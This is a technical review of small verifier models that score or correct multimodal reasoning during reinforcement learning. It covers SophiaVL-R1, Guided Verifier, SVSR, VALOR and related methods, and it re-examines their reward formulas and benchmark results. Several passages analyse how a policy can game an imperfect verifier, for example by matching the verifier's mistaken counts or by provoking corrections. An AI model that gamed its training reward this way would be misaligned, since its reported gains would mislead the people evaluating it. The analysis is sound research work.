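The small value of $\alpha$ is a simpler protection, because it stops the scorer from lifting a wrong answer above a right one when the rule checker awards 1 or 0. A right answer then earns at least 1, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 even with the best possible trace. On free-form questions, the scorer can still reverse the order of two rollouts, because the outcome reward measures word overlap with a reference text and may differ between them by less than 0.3.

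### Opposite scorers, same trust weight

The four café rollouts from earlier show what $\gamma$ can and cannot detect. Suppose an accurate scorer and a misled one each rate them. The table shows the advantages at the start of training.

| Rollout | Answer | Accurate score | Advantage | Misled score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 0.9 | +1.19 | 0.1 | +0.78 |
| Lucky | Right | 0.1 | +0.78 | 0.9 | +1.19 |
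| Slip | Wrong | 0.9 | −0.88 | 0.5 | −1.09 |
| Miscount | Wrong | 0.5 | −1.09 | 0.9 | −0.88 |

Under both scorers, the right answers average 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.7, so $\gamma = e^{-0.2} = 0.82$. With the misled scorer, the rollout that invents three cups gets an advantage 0.41 higher than the one that counts correctly. The difference would be 0.50 without the trust weight. Annealing reduces it to 0.15 by the last training step, so the update still favours the rollout with the invented cups throughout training.

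With the accurate scorer, the same weight weakens a useful signal. Slip's reasoning is good but its final number is wrong, so it deserves its 0.9, yet Trust-GRPO treats that score as evidence against the scorer. This may happen often, since Huang and colleagues found that such responses were common in Video-R1. Finding these responses is a large part of the reason for scoring traces.

A bias that affects right and wrong answers equally goes undetected. If the scorer overrates confident writing and gives 0.9 to Lucky and Miscount and 0.3 to Sound and Slip, right and wrong answers both average 0.6, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the biased scores count in full. Unlike overrating every rollout equally, this bias changes which rollouts the update favours.

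Fan and colleagues' case studies show large errors in the scores of individual responses. In a word problem about splitting a restaurant bill, a trace with an obvious arithmetic mistake scored 0.7, higher than a trace that reached the right answer, and the group's trust weight was 0.74. On a free-form question, a response that correctly identified eight key points scored 0.0, while one that identified six scored 0.8. Down-weighting a whole group does little about such errors, because it shrinks accurate and inaccurate scores by the same factor.

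### When every answer is right, or every answer is wrong

The trust weight compares right answers with wrong ones, and some groups contain only one kind. Fan and colleagues do not say what $\gamma$ is then. For any positive value, though, it makes no difference. If all the outcome rewards in a group are equal, the common reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the combined weight $\gamma\alpha e^{-s/T}$ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

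$$A_i = \frac{R_i^t - \operatorname{mean}(R_1^t,\dots,R_G^t)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1^t,\dots,R_G^t)}$$

The thinking reward alone then determines the advantages, at full strength, up to the last step of training. Trust-GRPO's two safeguards and the small $\alpha$ have no effect on them.

The effect can be large. Suppose all eight rollouts are right and the scorer gives seven of them 0.8 and the other 0.7. The rollout that scored 0.7 gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the only wrong answer among eight would get in plain GRPO. But it differs from the others by only one step on the scorer's scale, which could easily be noise. When all eight answers are wrong, the update favours whichever trace the scorer scores highest.

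Groups like this are probably common. If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight rollouts will be right in 43% of groups. Under plain GRPO the policy learns nothing from these groups, and setting $\gamma$ to zero for them would restore that behaviour. But it would also remove the scorer's signal where a good scorer can add the most, since only the scorer can distinguish Sound from Lucky when every answer is right.

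The definition also has a problem with transcription questions. Fan and colleagues describe the outcome reward for these as the negative word error rate, which is never above zero. If the code follows that description, no transcription can reach the 0.5 needed to count as right.

### What the thinking reward added

SophiaVL-R1 beat plain GRPO on MathVista by 71.3% to 69.9% and on MathVerse, another visual mathematics benchmark, by 48.8% to 45.3%. It also came out ahead on broader tests, for example by 85.4% to 83.4% on MMBench. The ablations are more informative about the verifier:

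| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 44.0 | 57.4 |
| Plain GRPO | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 |
| Thinking reward without trust weight or annealing | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 |
| Thinking reward with annealing only | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| Full method with an untrained 3-billion-parameter scorer | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 |
| Full method | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 |

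Adding the scorer without safeguards made the policy worse than plain GRPO on two of the three benchmarks, and on MathVista it erased the whole gain from training. Most of the recovery came from annealing, which added between 1.5 and 3.3 points, while the trust weight added just over one point. Annealing lowers the scorer's average weight over training from 0.3 to about 0.19, so the larger improvement came from relying on the scorer less. No ablation tests a constant weight of 0.19. A linear decay over the same range reached 70.2% on MathVista, so the exact schedule is probably not critical.

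Training the scorer also added 2.9 points on MathVista and 4.3 on MMMU. An early version of the paper concluded that even an untrained scorer beat plain GRPO, but its ablation table listed the untrained policy's scores in the row for plain GRPO. Compared with the GRPO scores in the main results, the untrained scorer raises performance on MathVerse and lowers it on MathVista and MMMU. The current version describes the untrained scorer as about level with plain GRPO.

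Differences of about a point are weak evidence here. Fan and colleagues tested on the 1,000 questions in MathVista's testmini split, so the lead over plain GRPO is 14 questions. The most striking gain on that split, from 24.3% to 35.1% on logic problems, appears to be four questions out of 37, judging by the increments between scores.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. Fan and colleagues tried a trust weight based on how much three scores for the same response vary. With scores between 0 and 1, this weight can never fall below 0.80, so using it is close to using no trust weight. The run with this weight scored 1.1 points lower on MathVista than the run without a trust weight (69.1% against 70.2%), but 1.4 points higher on MMBench (85.1% against 83.7%). If two nearly identical set-ups differ by more than a point in either direction, the benefit of the trust weight itself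 is uncertain.

The comparison with step-by-step scoring is even weaker. Fan and colleagues chose to score whole traces because a policy can inflate step scores by repeating valid steps or adding empty ones. They report that SophiaVL-R1 scores about 18 points higher on MathVerse than a model that uses a process reward model, VisualPRM. But that model has a different base, InternVL2.5-8B, so the gap cannot be attributed to the kind of verifier. All these benchmarks also grade final answers, so they don't show whether the traces got better.

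### A narrower job for a 4-billion-parameter verifier

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, measured the policy's reasoning traces. The task is to recognise memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together, such as a picture of a printer producing banknotes, captioned "make quick cash". The policy describes the image and the text, explains what they mean together, and judges the meme harmful or benign.

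The verifier is Qwen3-4B, used without further training and about half the size of the three policies it supervises. It receives the caption and the policy's description, explanation and verdict, but not the image or the correct label, and its prompt tells it not to judge whether the verdict is right. It scores three things, each from 0 to 3: whether the explanation connects a specific visual detail with a specific piece of text, whether each step rests on evidence the policy stated, and whether the verdict follows.

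Saha and colleagues argue that a model of this size can reliably judge consistency in a text, and they cite a trial run but give no figures. As with VerIPO, the verifier's narrow task has a drawback, because a policy that misdescribes the picture and then reasons carefully from that description can still get full marks.

The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + 0.4\,c\,V,$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, $V$ is the verifier's average score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $c$ is 1 for right verdicts and 0.25 for wrong ones. Right verdicts earn between 1 and 1.4, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.9. That is a much wider separation than in SophiaVL-R1, and a well-written argument for the wrong verdict gains almost nothing.

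The cancellation in unanimous groups applies here too, and it probably matters more because there are only two possible verdicts and the policies are fine-tuned on the correct labels before GRPO starts. That fine-tuning brought the Qwen2.5-VL policy to roughly 90% on the training dataset's own test. In many groups, then, all eight verdicts will agree and the 4-billion-parameter verifier will supply the entire signal.

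Saha and colleagues trained each policy with and without the verifier to isolate its effect. GPT-5.4-mini, which played no part in the training reward, graded the policies' explanations against ones that human annotators had reviewed and corrected. Macro-F1 measures detection by combining missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averaging the two scores. In each cell below, the first figure is for outcome rewards alone and the second is for outcome rewards plus the verifier.

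| Policy | Explanation quality (out of 2.6) | Macro-F1, same dataset | Macro-F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.250 → 2.327 | 85.2 → 85.2 | 54.7 → 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.254 → 2.321 | 95.8 → 96.9 | 62.6 → 62.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.271 → 2.301 | 85.3 → 90.6 | 55.5 → 53.9 |

Saha and colleagues report gains in explanation quality of 7.7, 6.7 and 3.0 points. These are raw differences multiplied by 100, which are easy to misread as percentages. As a share of the scale, the gains are 3.0%, 2.6% and 1.2%. The largest gains were in naming how the meme does harm, where scores on a scale of 0 to 3 rose by 0.19 for Qwen3-VL and 0.10 for the other two models. The test set has 96 memes, so a gain of 0.10 means the scores rose by at most ten points in total across all the explanations.

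The gains are small, but all three policies improved, and the judge had reference explanations that the verifier lacked. However, the judge and the verifier used overlapping criteria. The verifier's prompt reserves its top mark for verdicts that name the mechanism of harm, and the judge's scores also improved most on this criterion. A policy that had only learned to name some mechanism would have scored well with the verifier, though the judge should have marked it down if the mechanism was wrong.

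The verifier made no clear difference on unfamiliar datasets. The changes of −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points are all smaller than the 2.3-point standard deviation between training runs. The headline gain of 2.5 points in transfer to other datasets is the full method's improvement over supervised fine-tuning on labels, so it reflects the switch to GRPO as well as the verifier.

The gap was much larger on Harm-C, a set of memes about COVID-19, where the Qwen2.5-VL policy scored 55.0 with outcome rewards alone and 77.0 with the verifier. The policy had scored 74.2 before GRPO, so most of the gap comes from the drop under outcome-only training. The verifier may stabilise training, or that one outcome-only run may have failed for some other reason.

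Training directly on written explanations was no substitute for scoring them. When Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-VL policy on both labels and model-written explanations, it scored 78.4 on their own benchmark, compared with 90.0 when they used labels alone. The policy had learned the form of an explanation but could still get the meaning wrong. When shown the banknote printer with the caption "look like a million bucks", it described both correctly but concluded that the message was about financial empowerment.

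### Verifiers as the whole reward

In both systems, a correct label limits what the verifier can do, at least in groups with mixed answers. *No Labels, No Problem* removes the label, and nothing in training checks the final answer. Its method, VALOR, trains Qwen3-8B to answer spatial questions about images by writing a plan and then a Python program. The program calls other models to find objects, estimate depth and identify attributes such as colour.

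VALOR's reward has six yes-or-no parts. Ordinary code checks that the output has the right format and that the program runs, with dummy functions in place of the vision models. A language model checks the other four: whether the plan is logical, whether it covers the object properties in the question, whether it covers the spatial relations, and whether the program follows the plan. An output in the wrong format gets zero reward, and any other output gets a weighted sum of the remaining five parts. VALOR's version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it does not amplify small reward differences as happens with unanimous groups in SophiaVL-R1.

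Training on 800 questions raised accuracy on Omni3D-Bench, a benchmark of three-dimensional reasoning, from 37.5% to 43.9%. The test set has 100 questions, and half of the training questions came from the same benchmark, without their answers. Accuracy fell slightly on two counting benchmarks, where planning matters less. The researchers, at the California Institute of Technology, also used the verifier as a filter, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on outputs with a reward of at least 0.7. With the same vision models, this fine-tuning reached 38.3% on Omni3D-Bench, compared with 44.0% for reinforcement learning, which suggests that the low-scoring outputs also contain useful information.

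A second verifier improves the object detector. The detector runs with a low threshold, so it proposes too many boxes. The verifier then removes wrong labels, checks each remaining box in close-up and deletes duplicates. In a manual check of 100 samples, box accuracy, counting missed objects as errors, rose from 45% after the first of these three steps to 75% after the third. Fine-tuning the detector on the remaining boxes raised accuracy on one counting benchmark from 67.6% to 75.9%, a larger gain than the reasoning verifier produced on any benchmark.

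The reasoning verifier is Gemini-2.5-Flash and the box verifier is GPT-5-mini. Both are commercial models whose makers do not publish parameter counts, and neither is small in the sense that SophiaVL-R1's verifier is. The researchers chose them deliberately. When the researchers graded 100 outputs by hand, Gemini's grades matched theirs on 87%, and most of its errors were rewards it wrongly withheld. The grades from Qwen3-8B, the same model as the policy, matched on 15%, and those from Llama-3.2-11B on 7%.

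Figures that low only make sense if agreement means matching several judgements at once. Coin tosses would match all four judgements about 6% of the time, so Llama did hardly better than chance by that standard. However, a verifier that gets one of the four judgements wrong would still assign most of the reward correctly. The researchers did not train a policy with either of the smaller models, so the effect of those models' errors on VALOR's accuracy is unknown.

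## Verifiers that correct the reasoning

The scorer in SophiaVL-R1 grades a trace only after the policy has finished it. If the policy misreads a diagram in its first sentence, the rest of the rollout is usually wasted. In Guided Verifier, a method released in February 2026, a second model comments while the policy is still writing, so the policy can correct an early mistake before building on it. But a wrong comment can introduce an error into a trace that was correct until then.

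### Training a model to interrupt

The policy and the verifier both start as Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer vision-language model than the Qwen2.5-VL used in VerIPO and SophiaVL-R1. Without further training, this model is a poor tutor. The researchers found that it often got into long circular arguments with the policy that it failed to end.

They therefore built CoRe, a dataset of 2,792 tutoring dialogues, each about one mathematics problem with a picture. Prompts set up two roles. A student works through the problem in small steps, and a teacher checks each step, explains any error and suggests what to do next without giving away the solution. GPT-4o judged the steps repeatedly, and its votes decided which ones counted as valid.

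The labels mark 24,946 steps as valid and only 1,406 as faulty. A verifier that approved every step would agree with 94.7% of them, so this data could easily teach a model to approve too many steps. Repeated voting removes GPT-4o's random mistakes but not the ones it makes every time. The paper also says that CoRe avoids distilling a larger model, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o supplying the labels.

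The verifier is fine-tuned on CoRe for three epochs with its visual encoder frozen. This can teach the verifier how to comment and when to stop, but not improve how the encoder represents a diagram. Since the policy starts with the same encoder, the two models are likely to misread the same details.

### One rollout with a commentator

The policy then trains with GRPO on geometry problems, with eight rollouts per question, while the verifier stays fixed. In each turn the policy writes three to six short steps and ends with a question for the verifier. The verifier receives the image, the problem and the policy's steps, and replies with a comment and a flag. The flag is 1 if the verifier found nothing invented or incorrect, and 0 otherwise. The policy reads the comment and continues. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts a final answer, or after ten turns.

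The verifier does not see its own earlier comments. The researchers worried that it would otherwise approve a step merely because the policy had followed those comments. In their comparison, accuracy peaked at 0.75 with this design and at 0.70 and 0.71 in two variants that fed earlier comments back to the verifier. Earlier corrections can still reach the verifier, however, because the policy often repeats them in its next turn.

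Up to a constant, the reward for a finished rollout is

$$R = 0.8A + 0.1F - 0.1\,\frac{N}{T},$$

where $A$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, $F$ is the score for using the required format, and $N$ is the number of flagged steps out of $T$. The flags can change the reward by at most 0.1, so they cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one. In a group where every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, they can still decide all the advantages, as the thinking reward does in SophiaVL-R1.

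The researchers intend the last term to stop the policy from relying on help, and they argue that it guarantees this eventually. But the weights make it a weak incentive. Each intervention lowers the reward by $0.1/T$ and raises the expected reward by 0.8 times whatever it adds to the chance of a right answer. With ten steps, the policy benefits from provoking a correction if that adds more than 1.25 percentage points to the chance. The argument also assumes that the policy eventually does as well alone as with help, which is what it is supposed to show.

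### The theorem and the false alarms it leaves out

The case for correcting early rests on a short theorem. Suppose a solution takes $T$ steps and the policy gets each one wrong with probability $e$, given that all earlier steps were valid. Working alone, it produces an entirely valid solution with probability $(1-e)^T$. Now let a verifier check each step and miss a share $d$ of the errors. If the policy repairs every error that the verifier catches, the chance that a step stays wrong falls to $ed$, and the probability of a valid solution rises to

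$$(1-ed)^T.$$

With $e = 0.05$, $d = 0.3$ and $T = 10$, it rises from 0.60 to 0.86. Over thirty steps, it rises from 0.21 to 0.64. An error rate of 0.05 is close to the share of faulty steps in CoRe. The theorem does not require the two models' mistakes to be independent, because shared weaknesses only make $d$ larger.

It does assume that the verifier never rejects a valid step. In this report's terms such a rejection is a false negative, although the researchers call it a false positive. A remark after their proof adds a rejection rate $f$ for valid steps and treats every rejected valid step as lost. The chance that a single step ends up valid is then

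$$(1-e)(1-f) + e(1-d).$$

For the same ten-step example, this gives:

| Valid steps that the verifier rejects | Chance of a valid solution |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| 2% | 0.71 |
| 3.7% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.31 |

The verifier helps only if $f < e(1-d)/(1-e)$, which is 3.7% here. The limit is low because valid steps outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, which gives the verifier far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an error. The limit also falls as the policy improves, to 0.7% at an error rate of 1% per step. A verifier that helps early in training could therefore do harm later, even if its own error rates stay the same.

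The remark understates the verifier's benefit because a policy can keep a valid step after a false alarm, but it also overstates the benefit because the policy may fail to repair an error that the verifier catches. If the policy repairs only half of the caught errors, the chance of a valid solution is 0.72 even with no false alarms. The researchers say that fine-tuning on CoRe keeps false alarms rare, but the proof gives no values for any of these rates, so benchmark results are needed to determine whether the verifier helps in practice.

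### Help at test time and what the policy learned

The researchers tested policies alone and with a partner that comments as it does in training. The scores below are for policies of 8 billion parameters:

| Policy | Partner at test time | MathVerse (%) | MathVista geometry (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 46.83 | 67.31 | 62.44 |
| Untrained | Untuned 8B | 45.69 | 63.46 | 63.00 |
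| Untrained | Tuned 8B | 47.23 | 70.67 | 64.22 |
| GRPO | None | 47.77 | 73.56 | 67.33 |
| Guided training | Untuned 8B | 49.62 | 76.44 | 69.56 |
| Guided training | Tuned 8B | 51.07 | 77.88 | 72.11 |

Adding a verifier that had not been fine-tuned made the untrained policy worse on MathVerse and on MathVista's geometry problems. The paper's text reports an improvement on MathVista from 67.31% to 69.75%, but the second figure comes from the algebra column. Fine-tuning the verifier turned the loss into a small gain, but the untrained policy with the tuned verifier still did worse than the GRPO policy with no verifier.

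Smaller models offer a rough test of the false-alarm limit. A weaker policy makes more errors for a verifier to catch, so it should be able to tolerate a worse verifier. As expected, an untuned 4-billion-parameter verifier raised the MathVerse score of a policy of the same size from 43.76% to 46.14%. But contrary to the prediction, it lowered the policy's MMMU score by 2.3 points, while the 8-billion-parameter pair gained 0.6 points.

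Guided training of the policy added almost 4 points on MathVerse with the test-time verifier held fixed, while tuning the verifier added about 1.5. Part of the gain from guided training may come from better reasoning, and part from practice at following a verifier's feedback.

Testing the guided policy alone would separate the two. The researchers call the partnerless GRPO run their baseline, so it is presumably ordinary GRPO, in which case the comparison has no score for the guided policy on its own. If that row is instead the guided policy tested alone, only 0.9 of the 4.2 points gained on MathVerse remain without the partner, which is a poor result for the method. Testing the ordinary GRPO policy with the tuned partner would also help.

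Part of the pair's accuracy comes from the verifier's own problem solving, as an example printed in the paper shows. The problem is to find how far to rotate a line to make it parallel to another, and the policy's first answer is 50°. The verifier is instructed not to calculate the final result, but it replies that the line needs to turn by 20°. The policy then writes a justification for 20°, which is the correct answer.

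### A larger verifier is not always a better one

The researchers also tried other models as the verifier for the trained policy. They call these plug-ins, which suggests that they swapped the verifier only at test time.

| Verifier | MathVerse (%) | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 49.04 | 62.22 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.42 | 59.44 |
| QVQ-72B | 49.87 | 65.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.84 | 66.00 |
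| Tuned 8B | 51.07 | 72.11 |
| GPT-4o | 52.34 | 71.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.55 | 65.00 |

On MathVerse, the tuned verifier did slightly better than open models four and nine times its size. It scored 1.3 points below GPT-4o, although the text quotes both scores in a sentence claiming that it did better. On MMMU, it beat GPT-4o by one point.

On MMMU, the trained policy scored 65.00% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, lower than the 67.33% that the GRPO policy reached alone, even though Gemini-2.5-Flash was the best partner on MathVerse. The trained policy also scored below 67.33% with each of the four untuned open models in the table. Perhaps it had adapted to the style of comments it saw in training, so a stronger but unfamiliar partner could confuse it. These results don't show how training with a worse verifier would have affected the policy, because swapping the partner leaves the training unchanged.

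Getting better at solving problems did not make the policy a better verifier. The researchers took copies of the policy from four points in its training and used each as the verifier for the final version. MathVerse accuracy ranged from 46.93% to 49.52%, below the 49.62% reached with the original, untrained model as verifier. One copy often found a flaw and then ended the exchange instead of asking for a correction. The researchers conclude that verification is "orthogonal" to reasoning. One policy trained mostly on geometry is too little evidence for that conclusion, but the result suggests that models need to be trained specifically to verify better.

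### When the comment is wrong

The appendix describes a failure called misguided correction, in which the verifier invents a visual detail and pushes the policy away from correct reasoning. The example is a picture of four buckets holding 20 baseballs in total. The printed dialogue does not match the description, because the policy, not the verifier, says that each bucket holds six. The verifier marks down the policy's harmless first step, which asks how many balls are in one bucket, then approves the false count and the answer, 24.

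A real misguided correction appears elsewhere in the appendix, with the untuned model as verifier. The problem gives an angle of 110° where two chords of a circle cross and asks for another angle. The policy correctly writes that the crossing point is not necessarily the centre. The verifier's output describes this as overcomplicated and suggests halving 110°, a rule that holds for angles at the centre. The policy then writes that this is a good point and answers 55°, which the verifier approves even though the reference answer is 35°.

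With the tuned verifier, the policy got the same problem right, but its reasoning was unsound. It first reached 35° using an invented theorem. The verifier correctly identified the theorem as baseless but still marked the step clean. It then suggested comparing the angles by eye and choosing between 35° and 55°, and the policy kept 35°. In training, a rollout like this would earn the full accuracy reward even though the answer was basically a guess.

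False alarms can be less harmful. In another geometry problem, the policy correctly derives 40°, the verifier rejects the conclusion, and the policy gets the same result when it works the problem out again. The false alarm only makes the exchange longer and adds one mistaken flag.

The café question shows how a bad comment could affect the policy's parameters. Suppose the verifier miscounts the cups as six. Sound starts by counting five, and the verifier flags the step and prompts a recount. The policy then switches to six, takes one away and answers 5. Miscount starts with six cups and answers 5, and the verifier approves every step. Both answers are wrong, but with three steps each and correct formatting, Sound earns 0.067 and Miscount earns 0.1. If the rest of the group is wrong too, GRPO will favour the rollouts that matched the verifier's count from the start. If another rollout is right,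 both get a negative advantage, and the update makes even Sound's correct first count less likely.

The researchers report that the policy's hallucination rate falls during guided training and treat this as confirmation of their theorem. If the rate is calculated from the verifier's own flags, as the reward term suggests, it would be expected to fall as the policy learned to produce what the verifier accepts, even if the policy hallucinated just as often.

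### Training the policy to check itself

Running a second model at test time takes a lot of compute, and the policy may come to depend on it. *SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write its own checks and corrections, so that the model doesn't need a second one at test time.

GPT-4o writes the examples. It receives a question and the correct answer, then writes a trace that checks each attempt at a solution. If a check finds an error, GPT-4o writes that it will try again and corrects the error. Harder questions get more rounds of checking, and the last answer is always right. VerIPO imitates this behaviour by joining separate rollouts, whereas GPT-4o writes each correction in response to the previous attempt.

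However, GPT-4o has the correct answer in advance, so it can detect a failed attempt by comparing results and only then look for an error that explains the failure. The policy learns to write such checks but will not have the answer when it uses them.

After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these traces, the policy goes through several rounds of DPO on about 20,000 examples. In each round, the current policy generates several traces per question. A stronger vision-language model, which the paper does not name, ranks them by their final answers, their coherence and the quality of their self-checks. The chosen and rejected responses come from this ranking, and ambiguous pairs are removed. Qian and colleagues call the procedure semi-online because the pairs reflect the policy's current mistakes. The ranking model serves the same purpose as VerIPO's four checks, and any error in its ranking becomes a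 wrong label. Qian and colleagues do not test a weaker ranking model or measure how often this one is wrong.

Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 59.8% after fine-tuning and to 62.5% after DPO. Qian and colleagues also measured the checking itself:

| Stage | Correct verdicts (%) | Errors noticed (%) | Wrong answers made right (%) | Right answers made wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
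| Untrained | 39.87 | 48.18 | 10.15 | 1.22 |
| After fine-tuning | 56.12 | 61.92 | 16.81 | 5.31 |
| After DPO | 69.24 | 69.15 | 23.10 | 2.89 |

Guided Verifier's theorem assumes that every error caught is also corrected. However, the final policy noticed 69% of its errors but turned only 23% of its wrong answers into right ones.

The table also implies that the final policy flagged nearly a third of its valid steps as errors. Its share of correct verdicts and its share of errors noticed are both about 69%. Since the share of correct verdicts is a weighted average of the share of errors noticed and the share of valid steps accepted, the share of valid steps accepted must also be about 69%. Only 2.9% of right answers became wrong, so most of these false alarms seem to have taken extra time but done no other harm.

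Self-correction improves accuracy only if the first answer is wrong often enough. If the last two columns are shares of the wrong and right first answers respectively, the final policy gains from revising when more than 11% of its first answers are wrong. After fine-tuning alone, the threshold was 24%, because the policy had learned to revise answers but not yet when to do so. This fits the small change on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, where the untrained model already scored 83.9% and the final policy scored 84.1%.

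When the policy checked an answer by solving the problem again, it tended to confirm it. Arguing by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but was less accurate overall, so Qian and colleagues switched randomly between the two methods when they built the training traces.

All these figures call for some caution because parts of the appendix seem to be left over from a different paper, which makes the details of the evaluation harder to trust. The appendix describes AI2D as a collection of 26,500 video pairs and mentions a GRPO stage that is not part of the method in the main text.

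### Accepting a correction only if it scores better

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) lets a model learn from a guided attempt only after comparing it with an unguided one. Guided Verifier never makes this comparison. The guidance comes from the worked solution supplied with each training question, and a program checks the answers instead of a small verifier model.

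In the first pass through the data, the policy attempts every question without help. If all its attempts at a question fail, the next pass reveals the opening part of the worked solution. Further failures reveal more, and a success takes one part away again. In each later pass the policy first makes four unguided attempts. If the question has a hint, the policy then sees the hint, one of its earlier attempts and that attempt's score, and writes four new solutions from scratch. A guided solution $\tilde y$ becomes a training example only if

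$$r(\tilde y) > \max_j r(y_j),$$

where $r$ is the program's score and $y_1,\dots,y_4$ are the unguided attempts. The policy then learns to produce $\tilde y$ from the original question alone, so that it does not come to rely on hints. Ordinary GRPO on the unguided attempts continues alongside.

The method targets questions on which GRPO provides no training signal because every rollout fails. If an unguided attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a guided one with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in four attempts of each kind is $1-(1-p)^4(1-s)^4$. With $p = 0.05$ and $s = 0.4$, this chance is 89%, compared with 34% for eight unguided attempts.

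Phan and colleagues tested the acceptance rule, or gate, in a simulation with unreliable hints. Each hard problem requires four difficult decisions, drawn from eight types, and the worked solutions used as hints are always wrong about three of those types. With the gate, the simulated policy solved 99.5% of hard test problems. Without it, the policy also learned from failed rewrites and solved 12.8%, the same as when it copied the worked solutions directly. With the gate, an average of 7.4 accepted rewrites per run was enough because the same decisions recur across problems.

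This is strong evidence that the gate works under ideal conditions. In the simulation, a reasoned solution scores 1 only if every decision in it is valid, so the checker effectively checks the reasoning. In real training, the program checks only the final answer and its format.

The gains on real models are smaller when the method is compared directly with GRPO. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the method scored 40.7% on MathVista's mathematics questions and GRPO scored 39.6%. On the mathematics questions in MMStar, another multimodal benchmark, the scores were 45.2% and 41.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 41.1% to 73.7% on MathVista's mathematics questions, but 41.1% is the untrained model's score, so the gain includes whatever ordinary GRPO would have achieved.

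In a variant closer to Guided Verifier, the hint was a comment on the policy's mistake. The task was to combine four numbers to make 24, and a program generated the comments, for example that the policy's expression came to 12 and needed to be larger. Accuracy reached 36.7%, compared with 40.0% when the hints were worked solutions and 33.3% for a model trained on solutions that a much larger model had rewritten. The scores move in steps of one thirtieth, so each gap is probably a single question. The comments were exact because a program can do the arithmetic, but no small model can guarantee exact comments about a photograph.

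Learning from filtered rewrites did little to protect the policy from misleading hints. When Phan and colleagues gave it shuffled hints at test time, its score fell from 38.4% without hints to 25.5%. A policy trained with full hints fell from 33.6% to 20.4%, so each lost about 13 points. They report that the first policy resisted the misleading hints better, but its lead was about as large without hints.

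The gate lets through any wrong rewrite that the checker accepts. If few of the guided rewrites are right, wrong ones can make up a large share of the new training examples even when the checker's false-positive rate is low.

The gate can also pass a wrong rewrite because of its formatting. In the published examples, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1 and a badly formatted one scores 0. A wrong rewrite in the right format therefore passes if every unguided attempt is badly formatted.

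One published example comes close to this. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square above 1 that has a perfect-square number of factors. The policy's first attempt reached the right answer, 36, through a muddled argument about perfect numbers, and scored zero because the answer was not in the required box. The rewrite boxed the answer and added a correct count of the factors of 36, but kept the muddled argument for choosing 36. It received full marks, so the policy would learn the muddled argument as well as the required format.

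## How often small verifiers are wrong, and on what

Neither VerIPO nor Guided Verifier reports measured error rates for its verifier. Benchmarks are a rough substitute. Researchers give a verifier a fixed set of responses that people or a program have already marked, and count its mistakes before any training takes place. On multimodal benchmarks, general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters do little better than guessing. Models of that size improve a lot after training on verification and can match general-purpose models ten times larger. People are still far more accurate on the one benchmark below that tested them.

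### Small verifiers beside large models and people

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the wrong steps in a trace. It contains 2,866 solutions by large models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to questions about images. Thirteen annotators, who could see the reference answers, labelled the 26,950 steps as right, wrong or neutral. They averaged almost 700 steps each per day over three days, and the researchers rechecked only about a tenth of the solutions, so some labels are probably wrong.

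ViVerBench, from *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests perception more directly. In most of its 3,594 questions, the verifier has to decide whether an image matches a prompt. In one, the prompt describes a ship with a red flag, but the ship in the image has no flag. Half of the correct verdicts are "true", so guessing scores 50%.

| Verifier | VisualProcessBench (macro-F1) | ViVerBench (% correct) |
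|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 64.5 |
| Small model trained to verify | 62.0 (VisualPRM-8B) | 65.3 (OmniVerifier-7B) |
| Best large model tested | 62.3 (Gemini-2.0-Flash) | 74.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| People | Supplied the labels | 93.2 |

OmniVerifier-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its gains were uneven. Its score on questions about where objects are rose from 50.4% to 74.2%. After training, it scored only 56.6% on counting, against 91.8% for people, and 56.3% on mazes, against 99.7%. It beat people at one task, checking whether an image matches its LaTeX source code. These results suggest that a verifier of this kind would be little use for checking how many objects an image shows.

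Neither small verifier learned from hand-labelled data. For OmniVerifier-7B, GPT-5 wrote an accurate description of an image, then changed a detail to make the description false. In other examples, an image model repainted part of the picture and the description stayed the same. The labels are easy to produce and mostly reliable, but they cover only the kinds of mismatch that a program can introduce.

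VisualPRM's labels are noisier. For each step, a model wrote 16 continuations, and the step counted as right if at least one reached the reference answer. This rule is very lenient, since 16 guesses on a four-option question would almost always include the right answer, even after a false step. Wang and colleagues tried a stricter threshold, but the resulting verifier did worse.

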